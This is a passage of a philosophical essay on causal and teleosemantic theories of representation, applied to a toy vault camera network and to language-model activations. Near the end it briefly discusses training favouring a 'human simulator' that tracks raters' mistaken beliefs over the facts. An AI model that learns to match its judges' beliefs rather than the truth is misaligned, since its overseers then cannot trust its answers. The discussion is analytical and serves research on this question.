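Fodor's own solution, developed in his books of 1987 and 1990, looks at which causal connections depend on which others. Foxes cause Joan's state only because they look like cats and cats cause it. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too. But if Joan learned to tell foxes from cats, cats would still cause it. So the connection with foxes depends on the connection with cats, but not the other way round.

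As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state represents Fs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Fs cause the state.
2. If anything else actually causes the state, that connection depends on the connection with Fs, while the connection with Fs does not depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at one time, so that breaking the connection with Fs would break the others at once.

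The third condition excludes dependence that is only historical. For example, a dog can salivate at a bell because it first salivated at food, but its salivation is not a thought about food.

Cummins uses the story of Broomhilda to argue that the theory gets the order of explanation backwards. Her tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that children practise catching shrews. Broomhilda's state is about mice, so she is mistaken when a shrew sets it off. Yet shrews set it off only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would set it off only because she practised on shrews, so neither connection is more basic. Fodor can reply that, under the third condition, only her present dispositions matter, but Cummins finds that ad hoc.

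### Applying the test to the vault

In the toy vault, diamonds and fake pictures both turn the activation on by way of an image. The table shows what happens if we break each link in turn. The last column covers images from any source, including stored frames that someone feeds directly to the network.

| Change | Do diamonds turn it on? | Do fake pictures turn it on? | Do images of a diamond turn it on? |
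|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| a cloth hides any diamond from the camera | no | yes | yes |
| a screen hides any fake picture from the camera | yes | no | yes |
| new weights stop the network responding to the image | no | no | no |

On Fodor's theory, the activation represents diamonds only if its response to fakes depends on its response to diamonds. So the claim "if diamonds didn't turn it on, fakes wouldn't either" must be true, and the claim "if fakes didn't turn it on, diamonds wouldn't either" must be false. The cloth makes the first claim false, because fakes still turn the activation on. The new weights make both claims true. We get the result Fodor needs only if we judge the first claim by the new weights and the second by the screen.

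Cummins found the same difficulty with mice and shrews, which both cause a thought of a mouse by looking "mousey". He admits he has no decisive argument against using a different change for each claim, but he doubts that such a carefully arranged pair of claims could explain why a thought is about mice.

A perhaps more natural way to break the connection with fakes is to train the network to tell them from diamonds. This could work if the fake is imperfect, although training with the opposite aim could equally make the network respond to fakes and ignore diamonds. If the fake produces exactly the same frames as the diamond, no change to the network can separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the time when nobody could distinguish jadeite from nephrite and people called both minerals jade. Anything that stopped one mineral from causing the thought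 people expressed with the word "jade" would have stopped the other too, so the theory can't give that thought the content "jadeite", "nephrite" or even "jade".

However, the response to diamonds does depend on the response to images. If images stop turning the activation on, as with the new weights, diamonds stop turning it on too. But if the cloth stops diamonds from turning it on, images still can. The response to fakes depends on the response to images in the same way. So "the camera shows a diamond" meets all three conditions. "There is a diamond" fails the second, because images would still turn the activation on if diamonds no longer did. It would fail even in a world without fakes, since real diamonds also turn the activation on only through images.

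### Fodor's answer about the variety of images

Fodor considered this objection in 1990. It is strongest if there is only one image, as in the toy vault, but a real camera produces different pixels for every angle, distance and change in the light. Fodor can answer that the network's response to diamonds doesn't depend on its response to any single image, because if it stopped responding to one, the diamond could still turn the activation on through thousands of others.

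But the response to a frame doesn't depend on the response to diamonds either, as the cloth shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may then be no fundamental connection, in which case the theory gives the state no content.

A critic can also treat all the frames as one group. If the network stopped responding to any of them, diamonds would no longer turn the activation on, so the group passes the same test as the single image. Fodor can answer that the group has no limit, because with enough background knowledge almost anything could be a sign of a diamond, including a reflection in a guard's glasses or a note in a logbook. These signs may have nothing in common except their connection with diamonds, and it is doubtful that a law could cover such a mixture. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes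 both reasons Fodor gave in 1990 for denying that content is about sensory stimulation.

Fodor's answer is weaker for a network than for a person, because a camera with a fixed resolution can produce only a finite number of frames, and the weights determine exactly which of them turn the activation on. "A frame that turns this activation on" would be useless as a content, since the activation could never be wrong about it. A description of the images themselves, such as "a bright, many-sided patch above the pedestal", would be a more serious rival. If the network has one fixed camera, such a description might fit nearly all the frames that turn the activation on. A description that fits would be much harder to find if the network also recognised diamonds from other cameras, mirrors and written records, so Fodor's answer gets stronger as the network gains more ways to recognise diamonds.

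Even the connection with images may not be fundamental. According to the encyclopedia, Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a drug or a microelectrode could trigger a brain state without depending on any of its usual causes. If so, hardly any brain state would meet Fodor's second condition. Researchers can likewise write a new value into a network's activation, whether or not the network responds to diamonds or their images.

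### Which counterfactuals can researchers test?

Researchers can test the cloth and the screen by changing the network's input. They can also vary the light, or feed the network stored frames without a vault, and record the activation each time. These tests would show which frames produce the activation and how many different routes lead to it from a diamond. If researchers also had a reliable record of what was in the room, they could calculate something like Rupert's success rates.

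The new weights require a change inside the network, and many different changes would stop it responding to images of diamonds. Some would affect little else, while others would ruin its forecasts. Fodor's theory depends on what would happen if this connection alone were broken, and we can't determine which change comes closest to that by testing the network on inputs.

Dretske's theory depends on facts about training, some of which are easy to check. If developers saved the weights just before training ended, they can show that version of the network a fake and see whether the activation comes on. They can also calculate how training would have adjusted the weights in response. To find out what the network would have learned from recordings that included fakes, they would have to train it again, probably several times, because different random starting weights can lead to different results.

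The theories differ on whether such a rerun would be relevant. On Dretske's theory, what happened during learning helps determine the content, so the original recordings matter. Fodor's third condition makes that history irrelevant, but the existing network's ability to learn the difference between diamonds and fakes might still count as one of its present dispositions. Researchers could test that ability by training the same network further.

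## What does a function add?

According to most teleosemantic theories, things get their functions from their history, so history helps to settle content, as Dretske also thought. Functions also help to explain how a signal can be wrong. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. Dretske called this functional meaning. As Feser (2010) explains, the bell's function comes from people, so it can't explain how people's own thoughts have content. Dretske therefore looked for natural functions, which most plausibly come from biological needs.

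### Selected functions

Most of these theories define an item's function as whatever selection favored it for doing. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of a body part is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favor the genes for it. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin. If damage stops a person's gland from secreting any, it still has that function, because the damage doesn't change what the gland did for that person's ancestors.

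Cummins, who criticised Fodor's causal theory, proposed a different account of functions in 1975, in which a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole system. This makes malfunction harder to explain, because a part that can no longer contribute seems to have lost its function too. Some philosophers who prefer this account say that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way. That would not help with the vault, because a network that responds to a perfect fake is behaving as it usually does.

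Functions can change over time. Selection once favored the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flight is not a function of a penguin's flippers, so some philosophers hold that selection gives a trait a function only if it is recent. Many also hold that learning can create functions. It is a further question whether training a neural network can, and another whether a chance duplicate of a person, with no history, would have any thoughts.

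If an activation has the function of being on only when a diamond is present, it misrepresents the room when a fake turns it on. This can happen even if nothing in the network is broken. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* explains that some things get their functions from the devices that produce them. Those devices sometimes have to work in abnormal conditions, and what they produce may then be unable to perform its function.

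Selected functions also make content more stable than Usher's theory does. If content depends on past selection, a series of thefts with fake pictures doesn't change it once selection has ended. However, we still have to work out whether the activation's function concerns the diamond or its image.

### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can't indicate something false, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so.

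He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. The magnets pull the bacteria toward magnetic north, which leads them down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they follow it upward and die. This looks like a simple case of misrepresentation in nature.

But Dretske noticed that we can describe the function in more than one way. If the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free sediment is, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it. If they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still correct, because the bar magnet has changed the field. Selection doesn't seem to favor either description, since the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field. This is the distality problem again, with the field in place of the camera's image and the sediment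 in place of the diamond. A function makes error possible, but we can't say whether an error has occurred until we know how far along the causal chain the represented thing is.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a larger role. Suppose an animal has an inner state that correlates with whether a peanut is on its left or its right. Because of this correlation, the animal is rewarded when it reaches in the direction that matches the state, so it learns to let the state control its reach. The correlation then helps to explain why the animal reaches where it does.

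Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that this attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although the failure suggests how to build a better theory. One difficulty is that Dretske's indication requires certainty, but an animal may do well to run from a sign that is usually a false alarm, because being eaten is much worse than running for nothing.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

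Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory does not require certainty. She holds that a producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it, and that selection or learning must have adapted the two to work together. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that each therefore depends on the other performing its function in order to perform its own. A beaver that sees danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a group of mechanisms that control movement.

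To find the content, we look at past occasions when the consumer's response helped consumers of that kind to survive or spread, and ask what the representation had to correspond to for this to happen in the usual way. Diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers when there was danger nearby, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time. Millikan calls these conditions "Normal", but they need not be common. If most splashes were false alarms, the true ones would still explain why beavers dive. By the same reasoning, a predator's alarm state can be about bees even if harmless droneflies usually set it off.

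*Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. On Papineau's view, the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively because the responses are appropriate to those animals.

Millikan also requires a systematic rule that connects a whole set of representations with a set of conditions. The honeybee's waggle dance is her best-known example. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance in the hive, and the direction and length of its waggling run guide the flight of the bees that follow. If θ is the angle of the run from the vertical, n is the number of waggles and d(n) is the distance that goes with n waggles, the mapping rule is

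(θ, n) → nectar at angle θ from the direction of the sun, at distance d(n) from the hive

For example, four waggles straight up might mean nectar 200 metres away toward the sun. The rule also gives content to new dances. Even if no bee had ever danced at exactly 42.5° from the vertical, that dance would mean nectar at 42.5° from the sun, because the bees evolved to respond to the relationship between the angles and not to a list of separate dances. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether requiring this mapping helps to explain anything.

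The most discussed case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a state that its prey-catching system uses. The prey-catching system's function is to feed the frog, and it fed earlier frogs when the state corresponded to food. So on Millikan's theory the state means that there is frog food at that place and time. If the frog snaps at a moving pellet that it can't digest, it has made a mistake.

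The frog's ancestors also needed oxygen and gravity to catch food, but it would be odd if the frog's internal state were about those too. Defenders of Millikan reply that only conditions specific to the state count, which excludes oxygen because it is present whether or not the frog has seen anything.

### Neander's response functions

Neander thinks this gives the wrong content for vision science. Researchers usually assume that a visual system first represents what an object looks like, such as its shape and motion, and only later represents what the object is good for. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to. A producer responds to something when that thing causes it to do something.

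In toads, worms activate certain midbrain cells called T5(2) cells. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, describes Neander's test for which property of the worm is responsible. Cardboard activates the cells if it is small and elongated and moves in the direction of its longest side, while food that lacks these features doesn't. So the cells respond to shape and movement, and selection can't have favored them for a sensitivity to nutrition, because they never had one. By the same reasoning, the frog's state means that there is something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

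Neander's theory still allows frogs to make mistakes. A frog with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs, so its state misrepresents something large as small. But allowing for this kind of error does little to help the owner of the vault. Even if an activation were about the room rather than the image, Neander's test might give it the content "something that looks like a diamond", which would be true of a good fake.

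Neander adds a condition to exclude the light and the retinal image. Suppose selection favored a system for producing a state R in response to a distant thing C and also to a nearer cause P. R represents C and not P if selection favored the response to P because it was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. A toad's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to worms, so the state it produces represents the worm and not the light.

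Peter Schulte objected in 2018 that this condition can make perceptual states represent hidden properties, whereas Neander wanted them to represent only visible features. He imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. These toads respond to red as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's condition their visual state would represent potassium.

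A causal response also can't cover thoughts about the future because, as Millikan and others have pointed out, future events don't cause present thoughts. This doesn't refute Neander's theory, which she offered only for perception, but states about the future would need a different account.

### Shea's unmediated explanatory information

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines functions with correlations. He first defines a task function as an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances. In addition, either natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival must have helped to stabilise its production, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

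Shea then asks how the system's internal parts let it perform the task. A part in state F carries correlational information about a condition G if its being in that state changes the probability of G, so that P(G | F) ≠ P(G). The correlation is exploitable if it holds throughout some region, such as the animal's habitat, for a single underlying reason. Many correlations pass this test, so he needs a way to choose among them.

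On Nicholas Shea's account, a state represents a condition if it carries unmediated explanatory information, or UE information, about that condition. UE information is the exploitable correlational information that directly explains how a system's parts, by carrying out an algorithm, enable the system to perform its task functions. A correlation plays a mediated role if the explanation works only when we add a further correlation.

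Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a line to a power source. One internal quantity, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, correlates with the position of the power source. The robot computes δ = t − r, which correlates with the distance still to go, and sets its speed accordingly. These correlations explain why the robot arrives. The quantity r also correlates with activity in the robot's sensors, but that helps explain the arrival only if we add that the sensors correlate with the robot's position. So r represents the position and not the sensor reading. If noise gives r the wrong value and the robot stops in the wrong place, we can explain the failure as r misrepresenting the robot's position.

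The frog's task is to catch flies. Its internal state correlates with small dark things, but this explains how the frog catches flies only if we add that small dark things are often flies. The state's correlation with flies explains it without that addition, so the state is about flies. Shea thinks a system this simple doesn't settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and he uses "flyish" to cover both.

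As a rough test, Shea also asks which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. Suppose a small dark moving thing is present on 90% of the occasions when the frog's state occurs, 80% of those things are flies, and no fly is present on the other occasions. The state then coincides with a fly 72% of the time. Making its correlation with small dark things perfect, and changing nothing else, would raise this to 80%, while making its correlation with flies perfect would raise it to 100%. The test therefore favors flies, even though the state currently correlates more strongly with small dark things. Shea thus avoids the result that defeated the covariation theories, on which the nearer signal always did at least as well as the object.

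A state can represent something that didn't cause it. Shea imagines a frog whose state responds to patches of light on the ground where prey usually lands a moment later. The prey doesn't cause the state, but its correlation with prey still explains the frog's success, so the state represents prey.

Some systems use the relations among their internal states instead of each state's separate correlation with the world. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in particular locations. The pattern of which cells activate one another corresponds to the distances between those locations, and the rat uses this pattern to plan routes. Shea counts such a correspondence as content only if it helps explain how the animal performs its task. By this standard, a similarity between two networks' activations would establish shared content only if both networks used the structure they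 share.

The four theories give different verdicts on a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet.

| Theory | What settles the content | Content of the frog's state | Is the state mistaken about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what the state has the function of indicating | undecided unless the frog can learn new signs | undecided |
| Millikan | what explains the consumer's past success | frog food | yes |
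| Neander | what the producer has the function of responding to | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Shea | the correlation that directly explains the task | something "flyish" | yes |

Shea's theory relies heavily on the idea that some explanations are more direct than others. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that his account contains a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised, and Shea responds to her in his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*. In the book, he argues that causal explanations describe objective relations in the world, so the contents don't depend on anyone's interests. I think this is a reasonable assumption for the robot, whose task is clear. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what a system's task is, because the task can affect which correlation gives the most direct explanation.

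### Learning new routes to the same object

Dretske replied to the problem of the bacteria that they have only one way to find the sediment. Suppose instead that an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and either one alone produces the same inner state. The state is no more about the sight than the sound, so it seems natural to say it is about the snake. But it could still be about "the sight or the sound", and adding more senses would only make this list longer.

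Dretske therefore required that the animal be able to learn new signs. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can see and hear rattlesnakes and later learns to recognise their smell. At any moment, only a finite list of stimuli can produce its snake state. Garson argues that the mechanism producing this state has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat learns to use as signs of snakes, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to that particular list.

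This resembles Fodor's answer that almost anything could be a sign of a diamond, but improves on it by describing how new signs are added. Still, "whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits" is a description of stimuli. To explain why the rat learned one smell and not another, we have to mention that snakes have that smell and are dangerous. The theory then includes the snake because it matters to the rat's survival, not just because there are many ways to detect it.

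The reply also has trouble with innate perception, which seems to be about distant objects without any learning. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that even apart from this problem, Dretske's appeal to learning does not allow for misrepresentation.

### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's solution uses perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable property while sensory stimulation changes. A toad's T5(2) cells normally respond to an object 1 centimetre high whether it is far away, with an image covering 2° of the visual field, or close, with an image covering 32°. Since no single retinal image is present every time, Schulte concludes that the cells have the function of responding to the object.

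The various retinal images still form a list joined by "or". Schulte excludes this list by choosing the most natural (least disjunctive) cause. If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the most immediate. By this rule, the potassium-seeking toads' state is about red things rather than potassium.

Garson objects that constancy is only one example of Dretske's general idea that many stimuli can lead to the same state, and that Schulte gives no separate reason for requiring it. He also finds the preference for natural causes ad hoc, and notes that some animals do learn new signs. He thinks the choice between red and potassium is about which property of a distant object the toad represents, a different problem from distality. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are misdirected. He thinks Dretske's approach faces an empirical problem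 and another about response functions that change.

Balthazar raises a more direct difficulty for constancy. If the light had never varied while selection was shaping a visual system, the same pattern of light would have reached the eye every time, and the system's ability to cope with other patterns would have played no part in its selection. Schulte's argument therefore works only if the stimulation varied during selection.

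Even then, a constancy mechanism has to derive its output from something in the stimulation. Balthazar describes a simple one that treats the surface sending the most light to the eye as white. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a gray surface reflects half.

| Light falling on the surfaces | Light from the white surface | Light from the gray surface | Which surface looks white? |
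|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | the white one |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | the white one |
| 3 on the white one, 9 on the gray one | 3 | 4.5 | the gray one |

The white surface keeps looking white when the light is halved, so the mechanism achieves constancy. But in every row in which something looks white, the light from that surface is the brightest. This feature of the stimulation was present every time the mechanism worked, just as the white surface was, and it is a fairly natural property rather than a long list. Balthazar argues that the content therefore remains undecided between the surface and the light, and that Schulte's preference for natural causes cannot solve the problem because of the chemistry of color.

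A similar objection would apply to an image classifier that recognises a diamond from many angles. Its weights compute the answer from the pixels, so the images it treats alike must share some property that the weights pick out. That property may be too complicated to count as natural, and then Schulte's theory could still favour the diamond as the content. But we can't tell whether it is too complicated just from the classifier's success across angles, so we would have to examine the network.

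### Retinal images do not feed a frog

Millikan's theory suggests a simpler reply. The frog's prey-catching system evolved because it supplied food, which retinal images and light reflected from flies do not provide. The condition that explains its success is therefore the presence of food. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* contrasts her reading of the bacteria with Dretske's. On her reading, their magnets represent water without oxygen because that is what the bacteria need, so a bar magnet makes them misrepresent where that water is.

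I find this the most convincing of the three replies, because it works even for an animal with one sense and no ability to learn. It also explains why the other two seem plausible. Learning new signs and coping with changes in the light are useful because the animal needs to reach the same object each time. Shea uses a similar idea, since a correlation with the retinal image doesn't explain how the animal catches a fly unless we add that the image correlates with the fly.

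The reply works only if the consumer needs something beyond the signal. A machine selected for picking up real diamonds would not have succeeded with only an image of one. If a consumer needed only the image, the same reasoning would make the image the content.

Shea's example of a frog that spawns in pools of water shows how much the consumer's needs matter. Nearly all the pools in the frog's habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the plants' look and smell. The plants explain the regular pattern in its sensations, but the frog needs water and would succeed just as well in a pool outside a plant. Shea therefore concludes that the frog's internal state is about water.

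### Infected flies and the kimu

Explaining content by success can make the content too specific. A frog would gain nothing by catching a fly that carries a disease, or by catching one while a crow is standing nearby. Neander argued in 1995 that Millikan's theory therefore gives the frog's state an absurdly detailed content, something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby".

Millikan replies that the state could have such a content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing states that match that content. The visual system would then have to be sensitive to signals that carry information about infections and crows, and there are no such signals. This reply gives the producer a larger role than her early work seemed to. It also requires a fairly strict notion of carrying information, because if most flies are healthy, seeing a small dark moving thing raises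 the probability of healthy food as well as of food.

Shea answers that causal explanations don't normally list everything that might have gone wrong. We can explain why catching flies helped frogs to survive without mentioning that no crow ate them first. This seems to describe accurately how people explain things, but his answer again makes content depend on what belongs in a good explanation.

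Paul Pietroski raises a different objection in a story, published in 1992, about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu can't see color until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because the kimu that have it avoid being eaten.

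On Millikan's theory, B means that there is a snorf-free space, because the absence of snorf explains why the behavior succeeds. Pietroski thinks B plainly means that there is something red. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk toward the flag. Kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one in front of them.

Millikan accepts this result of her theory and distinguishes the property a state represents from the property that causes it. She argues that a tortoise can represent food in a certain direction although it can't see that something is nutritious. The philosopher Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a creature that enjoys red already has a reason to climb, and we may be describing what its states represent to explain how its brain works, not to make its behavior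 look sensible.

On Neander's theory, B represents red, because the kimu's visual system has the function of responding to red. Shea sides with Millikan if the kimu are as simple as the frog. He suspects that people disagree because they imagine the kimu consciously experiencing red, which the story doesn't require.

The vault's owner wants an activation to be about the diamond, even though only the diamond's image reaches the network. A theory that allows this has to let content go beyond what the system can detect, and the kimu example shows how strange the results can be. Shea's account suggests one way to limit them. He holds that perceptual states in complex animals often represent visible features, because the same state feeds into many kinds of behavior. If the kimu also used B to choose ripe fruit and find mates, the absence of snorf would explain only one of B's uses, while B's correlation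 with red would help explain them all.

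## Does training give a network's activations functions?

Frogs' eyes got their functions by helping ancestral frogs catch enough food to reproduce. A neural network has no such ancestors, and when it makes a mistake in training, a procedure just changes its weights. To apply a teleosemantic theory to networks, we have to show that this procedure is a kind of selection, and then work out what it selects for.

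### What gradient descent keeps

For every weight w, gradient descent calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which measures how quickly the loss L would rise if w increased slightly and the other weights stayed the same. It then makes the change

w → w − η ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a tiny forecaster has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 when the next frame will show a diamond and 0 otherwise, while b is 1 in a random half of the recordings and 0 in the rest. The forecast is f = ua + vb, where u and v are weights. The loss is ½(C − f)², where C is 1 when the frame shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. With learning rate η, each recording then adds η(C − f)a to u and η(C − f)b to v. The table shows both weights when half the frames show a diamond, η is 1, and each step averages these changes over all the recordings.

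| Step | u (weight on the useful activation) | v (weight on the random activation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both weights grow at first, because a forecast of 0 is too low on average and either activation raises it. Once u accounts for most of the diamonds, b mainly adds errors, and v shrinks back to zero.

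### Does this count as selection?

Selection needs variation, differences in what survives, and some effect of the survivors that explains why they survived. The table shows the last two. The useful activation keeps its influence on the forecast while the random one loses it, because each update multiplies an activation by the remaining error.

Variation is harder to find in training. Natural selection works on frogs with better and worse eyes that live at the same time, whereas gradient descent works on a single network and calculates the effect of a small change without building the changed network. Goldstein and Levinstein, who describe training as artificial selection of weights, concede that mutations are random while gradient descent moves each weight in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a difference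 between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

That answer overlooks the first step, in which u jumps from 0 to 0.5 before a has affected any forecast. a's past usefulness can't explain that jump, since the slope shows only that a would have been useful. After that, past usefulness can explain why u persists, because u would have shrunk if a had not been improving the forecasts. So if an item's function depends on what it did in the past, that function has to come more from the many steps that preserve a weight than from the step that first sets it.

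Neander's 1991 definition of a function mentions genes and reproduction, so it doesn't fit a network. Garson has a looser theory, on which a trait's function is whatever it did that led to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Retention is enough on its own, so a connection between two neurons can have a function if the brain kept it because of what it did and pruned competing connections. Garson requires a population in order to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but their hardness has no function.

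The activations within a single network arguably form such a population. They start with different random weights, and they compete. In the tiny forecaster, b loses its influence because a does the job better. Without a, v would settle at 0.5 instead of 0. If the activations do form a population, the lack of rival networks matters less.

However, training retains weights, while an activation lasts only as long as the network takes to process an input. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore assign functions to configurations of weights, based on their role in minimizing the loss. An activation could then get its function from the weights that produce it, since Millikan allows a device's products to get their functions from the device. But a role in lowering the loss does not by itself give weights or activations the function of carrying information about diamonds or anything else.

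### Functions from designers

Engineers choose a network's data, loss and structure for a purpose, and most artefacts get their functions from such purposes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies this idea to chatbots, arguing that their output can be true or false because their designers intended them to produce true sentences in answer to questions, even though the names in that output have no link to the chains of communication through which people pass names on. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also appeals to the makers, but concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers construct, and does not directly represent the world.

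Both proposals concern the whole model and what it writes. We can learn much less from them about activations, because an engineer who wants true answers usually doesn't know which activations will help produce them. Similarly, the vault's owner installed the system to protect a diamond, and would have had that purpose whether a given activation tracked the diamond or its image. To infer an activation's function from the system's purpose, we also need to know what the activation contributes and why training kept it.

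### Two conditions for being about the world

The most developed case that training can supply the right functions comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether the activations of a language model trained only on text can be about anything beyond text, independently of how people interpret them. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions that an internal state has to meet:

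1. It stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

They think the first condition is easier to meet. People write about fires, elections and rainstorms because they have encountered them, so the patterns in their text carry information about these things. This link is indirect, but people's own links to things are often indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are still about uranium. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that the indirect link is no special obstacle and says the difficulty lies in the second condition.

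To meet that condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word, from ultimate functions that it may perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. A common method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss

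L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here π(y₁) is the probability the model gives the preferred answer, and π(y₂) is the probability it gives the rejected one. π₀ is the corresponding probability before fine-tuning, β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its earlier probabilities, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the judges prefer true answers, activations keep their influence because they carry information that leads to true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these activations have the function of tracking the world, even if the model sometimes states falsehoods.

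Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's activations are about the world. He points out that the models are so impressive because of pre-training, the earlier training on ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, because many simple animals have states with content. The reply seems right, but it limits their conclusion. Fine-tuning can give functions only to the activations that it reinforces or would have changed, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this may cover only subjects on which the judges emphasized accuracy.

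### Can prediction alone be enough?

Their second, more tentative argument is that pre-training alone sometimes selects for activations that track the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so it is efficient to work out the situation first. Suppose a text contains 1,000 descriptions of each of the toy vault's four possible rooms, and any description may precede any of 100 questions about the room. A network that memorized the answer for every pairing of description and question would need 400,000 entries. A network that first matched each description to a room, and then looked up the answer for that room, would need 4,000 entries for the descriptions and 400 for the answers, or 4,400 in total.

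Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a system can predict the next words of a physics textbook more easily if it keeps track of the physics. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument works best in restricted domains with strict rules, and their main example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in a board game.

Something can have the function of performing an intermediate step. A heart pumps blood only as a means of keeping an animal alive, and pumping blood is still its function. Similarly, a network could have the function of tracking the world even if it does so only as a means of predicting text. Describing the step is harder. The network in the example sorts descriptions into four groups, which we could call four kinds of room or four sets of sentences that tend to have the same continuations. Both interpretations fit the 4,400 entries and the reason that training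 kept them.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure between a model's activations and some part of the world is not enough to give the activations content about the world, and that the main obstacle is that the model is confined to text. It still leaves open the empirical possibility of such content.

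### Facts or the judges' beliefs?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses teleosemantics to argue for the opposite conclusion. It holds that activations in a pre-trained language model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them toward human beliefs expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. The paper adds that some abilities that concern the world, including understanding, may not require states directed at the world.

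The fine-tuning formula gives this challenge some support, because it includes which answer the judges preferred but not which answer was true. Suppose the judges are mistaken about 5 questions in 100. An activation that tracked the facts would lead to the preferred answer 95 times, and one that tracked the judges' beliefs would do so 100 times. If the network could compute both equally easily, training would favor the second. Training favors the human simulator for the same reason when labelers make mistakes.

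Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a few mistakes don't determine a function, just as false alarms don't change what a beaver's splash means on Millikan's theory. Judges prefer some answers because they are true, so their truth helps explain why the activations survived training.

Shea's test of directness shows that the two sides disagree about the model's task. If the task is to win the judges' approval, a match with the judges' beliefs explains the model's success directly, while a match with the facts explains it only if we add that those beliefs are mostly right. If the task is to give true answers, a match with the facts is the more direct explanation. Both descriptions of the task fit the same training run. The developers' intentions favor the second, but relying on them makes the content depend partly on what the developers wanted, not only on what training did to the weights.

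Some training avoids this difficulty by rewarding models for answers that a program can check, such as code that passes tests. The reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, although the tests may not measure everything the developers care about.

### Is the connection to the world borrowed?

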